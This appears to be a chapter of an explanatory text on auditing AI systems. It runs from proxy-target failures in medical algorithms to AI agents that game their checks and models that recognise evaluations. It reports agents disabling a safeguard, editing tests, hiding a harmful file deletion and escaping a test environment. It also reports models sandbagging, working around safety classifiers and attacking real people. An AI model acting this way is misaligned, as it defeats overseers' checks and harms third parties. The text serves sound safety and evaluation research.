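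Testing on fresh files doesn't help if a program can do well on the proxy without serving the goal. Suppose the score counts first-year payments, and one program in 100 favours people who pay for a year and then default, which puts its score ten points above its real worth. Among ten programs, there is about a 10% chance that at least one has this fault. Among 1,000, several almost certainly do, and the extra ten points make it likely that one of them wins. It will win again on fresh files, because those also cover only the first year. Training a neural network is a search of this kind on a much larger scale, since every step moves the weights towards whatever improves the measured result.

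### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American health systems run programs that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so health systems use software to find patients who would benefit most. As *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, developers often design this software to predict a patient's future medical spending as a proxy for need.

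*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this type. Sicker people generally cost more, but spending also depends on how easily a patient can get care. Of two equally ill patients, one might see specialists regularly and cost $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicted both bills exactly would rank the first patient as needier. In the United States, Black patients have had less access to care than White patients, so the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients.

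An auditor comparing the algorithm's errors by race would have missed this, because it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional check on the validity of the measure would also have found no problem. That is true of a check on whether spending reflects the use of health care, but not of a check against illness itself. Obermeyer's team found the fault by comparing the scores with more direct measures of health, which showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, the team estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra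 help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The comparison required scores and medical records, but no access to the algorithm's internals. Someone who read the computation would have found that it predicted costs well, as the developers intended. The choice of target appears in the design documents, so an auditor with only outside-the-box access could have questioned it.

Obermeyer and colleagues later corrected the algorithm by changing its target. The new version was fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), which adds that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Choosing among targets may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions using 1,024 patients, 3%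 of those available, and found this enough to identify the least biased target. But the number of chronic conditions is still a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file, so the count may understate their needs for much the same reason that cost does.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

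The team decided against using the neural networks on patients because of what a less accurate model had learned from the same data. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) recounts that this model, which produced readable if-then rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

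The rule was therefore accurate, and would have stayed accurate for new patients as long as doctors kept treating asthmatics the same way. But the project's goal was to use the predictions to decide who would get that treatment. The data recorded deaths after the usual care, while the doctors needed to know the risk of death without a hospital bed. Caruana (2022), who worked on the neural networks, says the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

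Reading the rule exposed this fault without putting any patients at risk. A better outcome measure would also have exposed it, but to collect that data, doctors would have had to send asthmatic patients home and count the deaths. Caruana, Lou and colleagues note in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care to get unbiased data.

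The team reasoned that the neural networks had certainly learned the asthma rule because the rule-based model had, but nobody found the rule inside the networks. The inference was plausible but not conclusive, since models trained on the same data can work differently. The researchers knew several ways to correct how the networks handled asthma, such as removing the feature and retraining. They were more worried about patterns they hadn't noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then learn that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a form they could see and correct by changing one weight.

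An auditor with black-box access could have caught the asthma rule by changing the asthma entry in a patient's file and comparing the two predictions. The data Caruana and colleagues analysed had only 46 features, so the auditor could feasibly test every one this way. Testing for effects that depend on several features at once would be much harder, and a doctor would still have to judge which results were dangerous.

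The 2015 study reanalyzed data from 14,199 of the project's patients, 1,542 of whom had died, using a new type of readable model. The model has a curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It sums their values to get the log odds of death, which is the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. The baseline risk of about 10% corresponds to log odds of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to 13.6%, and being under 50 subtracts about 0.25, which lowers it to 8%. Anyone can read these adjustments from the age curve. The model's AUC on 4,352 test patients was 0.857, slightly above 0.846 for random forests, a more opaque method, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

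The asthma rule appeared again, along with two similar patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not recognised. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. They could repair the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing it to show a higher risk. Either repair would probably lower the model's test score a little, because the asthma pattern also holds among the test patients. A developer who compared the models by AUC alone would then choose the dangerous, unrepaired version.

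Readability helped because doctors could recognise a rule that contradicted what they knew. The curves show associations in the data, not causes, so doctors could miss an equally misleading rule that matched what they expected.

### Chest X-rays and the marks on them

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these groups took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way. They took positive images from a public collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital.

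The networks did well on new images from these two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images did well on Spanish images but poorly on the original collections, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues tested two other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning shortcuts, generalised no better. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients might have had no visible signs of disease in their lungs. When the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, the drop remained.

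They then used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's result by tracking how the output responds to small changes in the image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the images, the diaphragm, and the letters radiographers use to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources. The researchers also trained other networks to make negative images look like positive ones and vice versa. Those networks altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often altered the letters too.

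DeGrave and colleagues checked that the letters mattered by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive image. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the odds for the negative image by more, and none lowered the odds for the positive image by more. Swapping the letters is a purely behavioural test, like changing an applicant's district. The saliency maps helped by showing which of the many details in an X-ray to change.

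DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a system can pass a test at a new hospital by using a shortcut that works there too. If men were more likely than women to be positive at both hospitals, a network could gain accuracy at both by recognising a patient's sex, which networks can do from X-rays. The patient's position in the image differed between positive and negative cases in both the Spanish and the original data, and the networks relied on it. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. That conclusion rests partly on measurement and partly on inference, because they showed that some shortcuts carry over to new hospitals but didn't measure how much of the remaining performance depended on them.

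An auditor can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a diagnostic model could learn that shortcut too. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. It can only rule out shortcuts for which somebody has built a detector. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) says that collecting more images doesn't necessarily help, and names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found few clinically usable models.

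### Better outcomes and inspection

In principle, the right outcome data would have exposed all three medical faults. Obermeyer's team could get such data because the patients' records already included measures of illness. The pneumonia researchers could not ethically collect theirs. The X-ray researchers had images from other hospitals, but those images shared some of the original shortcuts. To separate the remaining shortcuts from real signs of disease, they would have needed to know what the shortcuts were, and inspection helped identify them.

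Similarly, inspection can't reveal a bad target to someone who doesn't question the goal. An engineer who believed the care-management algorithm was meant to predict spending could have understood every line of it and approved it. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use, which is disputed in medicine. Their study supports using such methods together with external tests, since each contributed something the other had not. The three cases can't show how often either kind of audit misses a fault, because each case became well known only after someone had found the fault.

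### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

A diagnostic model can only exploit patterns in its data, but an AI agent that writes and runs code can also act on the test. Developers usually score agents with an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests (small programs that try out a piece of code), and passing is a proxy for doing the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

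In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the transcripts of its own evaluations for cheating. A language model read the transcripts, and people confirmed each successful cheat. In every case, the evaluation's checks had worked as written, but they tested only the result.

| Task | What the check tested | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Use a known software flaw to send a server into an endless loop | Whether the server stopped responding | GPT-4o sent random data until the server was overwhelmed |
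| Fix a bug that made an internal safeguard fail | Whether the unit tests passed | o4-mini switched off the safeguard |
| Break into a simulated system and find a secret string | Whether the string was correct | GPT-5 found it in a published solution |

Successful cheating was fairly rare in these records. o4-mini passed 5 of 498 coding tasks with code tailored to the tests that would not have worked as a real repair. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, several models edited the test files, but the scoring system restored them before grading.

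Later studies found much more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. With the standard instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved a cheat. Kouremetis contrasts this with an earlier government audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark. The 37.1% is a share of passes and the 0.3% is a share of all logs, but cheated passes still made up about 15% of all runs with the standard instructions in the newer study.

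Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under one of the stricter prompts than without it. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test. If the cheating rate falls after a developer closes one loophole, the lower rate may therefore measure only how well that loophole is closed.

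*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, 2026) reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute examined attempted to cheat in cybersecurity tests. The Chinese-language report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would have inflated the scores. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

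Models now differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives rates at the high end of the range, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A check that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

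With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1% (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%). The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too wide to be due to chance, but a low rate here may not hold in other scenarios or working conditions.

How often agents cheat can depend heavily on conditions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely did so alone. On a new task with no teammates' work to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those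 who had seen an empty record. An audit of single agents could therefore greatly underestimate how often the same model cheats in a team.

Teams of agents can also cheat on a scale that no single agent could. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

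Investigators found most of these cheats without looking at a model's internals. The loan program decides on a file in one hidden step, but an agent issues commands that a transcript records, so part of its decision procedure is visible from outside. Reading transcripts takes time, and automated readers make mistakes. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks, and an agent that uses one leaves a detectable trace, which makes the count automatic and reliable for those loopholes.

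A transcript gives weaker evidence about an agent's aim than about its actions. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and notes that some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. When GPT-4o flooded the server with random data, it might have misread the task or knowingly exploited a weak check, and the transcript would contain the same command either way.

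## When the system can recognise the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. In the test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The software detected signs of this, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car appeared to be moving. It ran the exhaust controls at full strength during the test and at reduced strength on the road, where the cars released far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of common air pollutants. An AI agent that edits a test file leaves a trace in its transcript, but a Volkswagen left no trace of cheating during the test because its emissions really were low at the time.

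Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap by measuring diesel cars' exhaust in ordinary driving for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which studies vehicle pollution. The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how the researchers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them over set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and tested two of the three on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the federal NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20.

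The researchers found the problem without reading the software. According to a timeline from the university's emissions research centre (CAFEE, 2019), they ran the tests from March to May 2013, and their final report is dated 15 May 2014. Volkswagen engineers made their admission to the California regulator almost 16 months later, on 3 September 2015.

Their measurements showed that the laboratory results did not hold on the road, but not why. A diesel car may also pollute more than its test result because of hills, cold weather or hard acceleration, and high on-road readings in Europe came before the American study. Establishing that the software recognised the test required a different kind of evidence, in this case the engineers' admission.

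A loan program that worked like the Volkswagen software would pass even the bank's test with the invented applicant. Suppose the bank runs all its test files on Sundays, when no real customer applies. Under rule C, the program follows rule A on Sundays and rule B on every other day. It approves the woman from the district, whose repayments would take 25% of her income, in the Sunday test, but refuses a real applicant just like her on Monday.

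### A theorem about recognisable tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem formally, using four concepts.

| Concept | Definition | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation regime, *E* | A test procedure that lets the tester observe a finite set of interactions, *H*(*E*), out of all possible ones | The Sunday files |
| Signal, *Z* | Anything the system can observe that is correlated with *E* | The day of the week |
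| Policy, π | The probability of each action, given the interaction so far and the signal | The decision on a given file on a given day |
| Indistinguishability set | All hypotheses about the system that fit every possible test record exactly as well as the true one | Rules A and C, among others |

A hypothesis, written θ, specifies what the system would do in every possible situation, whether or not anyone tests it. Each hypothesis therefore fixes a policy π(*a* | *h*, *z*), which is the probability of action *a* after the interaction *h* when the signal has the value *z*. Let P(*D* | θ) be the probability that the test produces the record *D* if θ is true, and let θ₀ be the hypothesis that is in fact true. The indistinguishability set contains every θ for which

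P(*D* | θ) = P(*D* | θ₀) for every possible record *D*

The theorem assumes that the tester sees only behaviour, and only within the finite set *H*(*E*), that some of the hypotheses under consideration have policies that depend on the signal, and that at least two hypotheses agree on everything inside *H*(*E*) but differ somewhere outside it. Under these assumptions, no test within *E* can tell those two hypotheses apart.

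The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of each input from the tester and each response from the system, averaged over the values of the signal that can occur in the test. If two hypotheses give the same responses to all of these inputs and signals, every factor is the same, so the record is equally probable under both. A tester who had to guess which hypothesis was true would do no better with the record than without it.

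The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that two such hypotheses exist, and Block showed with his example of stored conversations that one can construct such a pair for any finite test. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the worrying hypothesis is. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility, and notes that it depends on having no other grounds for expecting particular behaviour outside the test. An auditor who has such grounds, for example from knowing how the developer trained the system, can still favour one hypothesis.

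An auditor who suspected rule B could expose it with one well-chosen applicant. Rule C would pass a test with any applicant the bank can invent, because it treats all of them correctly on a Sunday. Even two million Sunday files would not change the odds between rules A and C, just as the 200 old files did not change the odds between rules A and B. More tests help only if the signal is sometimes missing. If 1% of the test files carried a weekday date by mistake, and all the files described applicants whom rules A and B treat differently, 300 files would have about a 95% chance of revealing rule C.

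A system can do this without having anything like an intention. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that must cross a grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. One possible agent avoids lava everywhere. Another steers by the guardrails and fails without them, the same kind of shortcut as using position in the pictures of stars and moons. A third prefers short routes, and takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky one where they are not. All three would pass the 1,000 tests. To show that a real language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro also built a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, that complied perfectly when a prompt explicitly signalled a test but diverged when the prompt did so implicitly.

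### How often models recognise tests

Language models now recognise many of the tests that developers give them. In its automated audits, Anthropic has one AI model put another through thousands of staged situations, then checks the transcripts for signs of evaluation awareness. Claude Mythos 5.2 showed awareness that affected its behaviour in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures appear in a critical essay by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

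The score is based on mechanistic evidence. An AI investigator examines each transcript with tools that translate the model's activations into text, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readouts contain no sign of the model treating the situation as a test. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or more mean the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or more, so the 43% excludes any in which Mythos 5.2 recognised the test without acting on it.

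The 43% also doesn't mean that the model misbehaved, or hid misbehaviour, in that share of cases. The choice in question might be a more careful answer, a refusal or a harmful act. This is the main criticism from cheema, who credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure awareness but finds almost no estimate of how much that awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The score rose from 35% to 43% between two versions of Mythos, but readers can't tell from this how much less to trust the later audit.

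Older figures are hard to compare with these. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. That figure counts suspicion whether or not it affected a choice, so the 29% and 43% figures measure different things and don't show a trend.

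Counting only what models write would miss part of the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a staged conversation, covering many months, with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. The model responded well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly pointing them towards a therapist and the people in their life. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the readouts described it as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The model did not consider in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play or a test until much later, and then only briefly.

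In an experiment with 32,000 runs on six models, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* also found that models' written reasoning about being tested was a poor guide to changes in how often they refused. Test-like wording in the prompt predicted those changes better. The result is a correlation, so the wording may have affected refusals for reasons unrelated to awareness.

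Other developers have the same problem. OpenAI said in late 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (*OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found its highest rate of stated awareness of being tested in Meta's Muse Spark. The model named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

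Removing the examples from training may not prevent this. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a project that trained a model not to scheme, after first filtering out the examples that showed evaluation awareness. Awareness still rose during a small training run. The speaker expects the same at any developer that trains modern models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. One small run is weak evidence for such a broad forecast, though the reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo are all consistent with it.

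This uncertainty has begun to affect formal safety judgements. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals and rated its agreement as "Uncertain", citing evaluation awareness as its main concern. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

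### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would. Cheema's essay calls this evaluation invariance and quotes Anthropic's published principles for Claude, under which the model may say that it suspects a test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. If a model met this standard perfectly, its awareness of the test would not damage the audit. The model behaved well in the emotional-support conversation while representing it as a graded exercise, but the readouts can't show how it would have treated a real user in the same position.

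To measure the effect, an auditor has to vary the signal and keep everything else the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot that gave models an opportunity to cheat. It compared the original prompt with a version that added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the added line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. An auditor who tested only with the added line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate on the original prompt by a factor of nearly five.

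The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single scenario, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Telling a model that it is in a test is different from letting it work that out. The added line may act as a reminder to behave well, which would exaggerate the effect of awareness. The model may also have recognised the honeypot in some runs without the line, which would make the comparison understate the effect.

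Other results from the same work suggest that the kind of test matters. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with weaknesses in its scoring, and peralice concluded that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Ranking the models on honeypots alone would therefore have made Fable 5.2 look far more honest than the full evidence supports.

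Awareness can also make conduct worse. In some transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged, Mythos 5.1 internally represented the environment as fake and the situation as an invitation to take an unauthorised action, and then took the action. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises against discounting such cases on the grounds that the model might have acted differently had it believed the situation was real. The paper investigates a July 2026 security test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the exercise, and finds that the model often reasons, on invalid grounds, that its targets are simulated. A model that makes this mistake can harm real people while believing the situation is fake.

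Good conduct is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI repeated the scenario, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026). The cause may be better training or greater awareness of being tested. Both would produce the same outputs, but only better training would give any assurance about use outside the test.

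Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of audit transcripts, that awareness of being tested shapes 43% of them, and that the model never misbehaves in those. The misconduct rate in the other 57% is then 0.01 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75%. If that 57% represented ordinary use, the audit would understate the problem by less than half, which is tolerable for many purposes. It probably doesn't, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the ones that offer the strongest temptation. A model that behaves well in those scenarios because it recognises them as tests has given no evidence about how it would handle a real temptation of the same strength. The true rate for those situations could be 5% or 50%, and the audit figure would still be 1%.

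Awareness can also distort tests of ability. A model might sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, to avoid the restrictions that follow from a high score. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a model grade 500 transcripts from biological tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and none scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This is reassuring about open sandbagging, but the review was black-box, so it could not catch underperformance that looked like an honest mistake. An aware model may also score too high. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a web-search benchmark and recovered its protected answers, so the score no longer measured searching.

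### More realistic tests

The most direct remedy is to weaken the signal. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let *R* be the situation, test or use, with each equally likely. Let *V* be the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any kind of action. Then

*V* ≤ √(2 × I(*Z*; *R*))

where I(*Z*; *R*), the mutual information, measures how much the system's observations reveal about the situation. If those observations let it identify the situation correctly 60% of the time, in tests and in use alike, the information is 0.020 (in natural-logarithm units) and *V* is at most 0.20. A model that misbehaved in 1% of tests could then misbehave in at most 21% of uses. If it could identify the situation 90% of the time, the limit would be 0.86, which rules out very little. With no information at all, behaviour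 would have to be the same in both.

A model's general level of suspicion matters less than whether it can tell tests from real use. Ivanov, who designs realistic tests, argues that the aim is to make the two indistinguishable, and reports making some tests that a model could not distinguish from records of real use. Ivanov accepts that models may then also suspect a test during ordinary use. If a model treats half of all conversations as tests, whether or not they are, its testers still see an accurate sample of its behaviour.

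The limit is much less helpful for rare and serious harm. A model that does harm in no tests and in one use out of 1,000 has a *V* of only 0.001. It could do this by responding to a situation that occurs in one use out of 1,000 and never in a test, although a model using that cue to tell tests from real use would be right only 50.05% of the time. Tests can therefore be almost perfectly realistic on average and still not reveal behaviour that depends on a rare situation they leave out.

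Some behaviour is easier to test realistically than other behaviour. For ordinary chat, OpenAI can replay real conversations with a new model. An agent, however, sees files, tools and responses from other computers, and any inconsistency among these may reveal the test. Nobody can stage the most important scenarios for real, such as an opportunity to sabotage a power grid. Connecting a test to the outside world makes it more realistic but exposes other people to the model's conduct. AISI allowed internet access in its July 2026 test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

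### Evidence from use

The university researchers avoided the problem of realism by driving the cars on real roads. Others soon did the same on a larger scale. ICCT (2014), published in October, reported results for 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 km. Most of the people who supplied its European data belonged to a working group preparing to add on-road tests to the EU's approval process for new cars.

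AI developers can likewise monitor their models at work. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very occasionally, the model launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that search for misbehaviour.

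A low rate of this kind comes from real work, so an artificial test scenario can't explain it, but it still depends on what the monitors can catch. A car's exhaust contains the pollutant whether or not the software recognises the instrument, but an AI monitor usually has to judge a model's conduct from its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. If a model can recognise a test, it may also be able to recognise a monitor, and the monitored work then becomes another evaluation regime in Santos-Grueiro's sense.

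Evidence from use also arrives late. The Volkswagens were already on sale when the researchers measured their emissions, and correcting a car's emissions is easier than undoing a successful sabotage. Using a model internally before release reduces this risk, but an AI company's employees give it different tasks than the public does. Outside auditors usually can't see records of internal or public use unless the developer shares them.

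### Changing the signal inside the model

An auditor with white-box access can leave the test as it is and alter the model's internal representation of being tested. In the loan example, the bank would submit its usual file on a Sunday but change the stored day to Tuesday inside the program. If the program used rule C, the woman with the 25% repayments would now be refused. The theorem assumes the auditor only observes behaviour, so it doesn't apply to an auditor who can do this.

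A language model has no labelled field for the day, so researchers must first find the signal. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study named after the tendency of people to change their behaviour when someone observes them, identifies activations that correspond to test awareness. They lie along a direction in the space of all the activations at one point in the network. If *x* is the list of activations at that point and *v* is the direction, the researchers can replace *x* with

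*x* − α*v*

where the number α sets the strength of the change. Take a network with only two activations, *x* = (3, 1), in which the direction of test awareness is *v* = (1, 0). Setting α to 3 gives (0, 1), which removes the awareness and leaves the other activation alone. A negative α strengthens the awareness instead. The researchers can then run the same prompts with more or less of it and compare how the model behaves, which yields the size and direction of the effect.

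The researchers applied the method to several open-weight reasoning models, on both realistic and hypothetical tasks. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, an account of the same project, reports that test awareness significantly affected safety-related behaviour and that the effect differed between models. An auditor therefore can't apply a correction measured on one model to another model's audit scores.

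The result depends on how well the direction isolates the model's awareness of being tested. Real activations number in the thousands and overlap in what they represent, so a direction that separates tests from ordinary use may also carry caution about strangers or a sense that a story is fictional. If the model behaves worse after the change, the auditor may have removed its caution instead of its awareness. Subtracting random directions of the same length is a partial check, because it shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the network at all. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may not act on its awareness, or it may also represent the test elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro sees internal evidence as a possible way around the theorem, but considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to reliably good behaviour rather than a habit that holds only under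 test conditions.

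## How evidence about internal workings is produced and how it fails

Before researchers can remove a model's awareness of being tested, they have to find it among the activations. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect a few thousand answers that they know to be honest or deceptive, run the model on each, and record the activations at one point in the network. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

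*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

comes close to 1 for the deceptive answers and close to 0 for the honest ones. Here *x* is the list of activations, and *w* · *x* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. With *x* = (3, 1), *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −4, the sum *w* · *x* + *b* is 1 and *p* is 0.73. Fitting the probe changes only *w* and *b*, so the model stays as it was.

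A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations separates the two groups of answers. But the model might not use that sum, as with the district in the bank's network under rule A.

The probe may also have learned some other difference between the groups. If all the deceptive answers came from role-play prompts and all the honest ones from ordinary questions, a probe that detected only role-play would get a perfect score. The X-ray networks did well for the same reason when their positive and negative images came from different collections. A probe for deception therefore needs testing on kinds of deception that its training examples didn't include.

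### Rare deception and false alarms

Suppose a probe passes such tests, catching 95% of deceptive answers and raising a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. The chance that an alarm is correct then depends on how common deception is. The table gives the results for a million answers.

| Share of answers that are deceptive | Deceptive answers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
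| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

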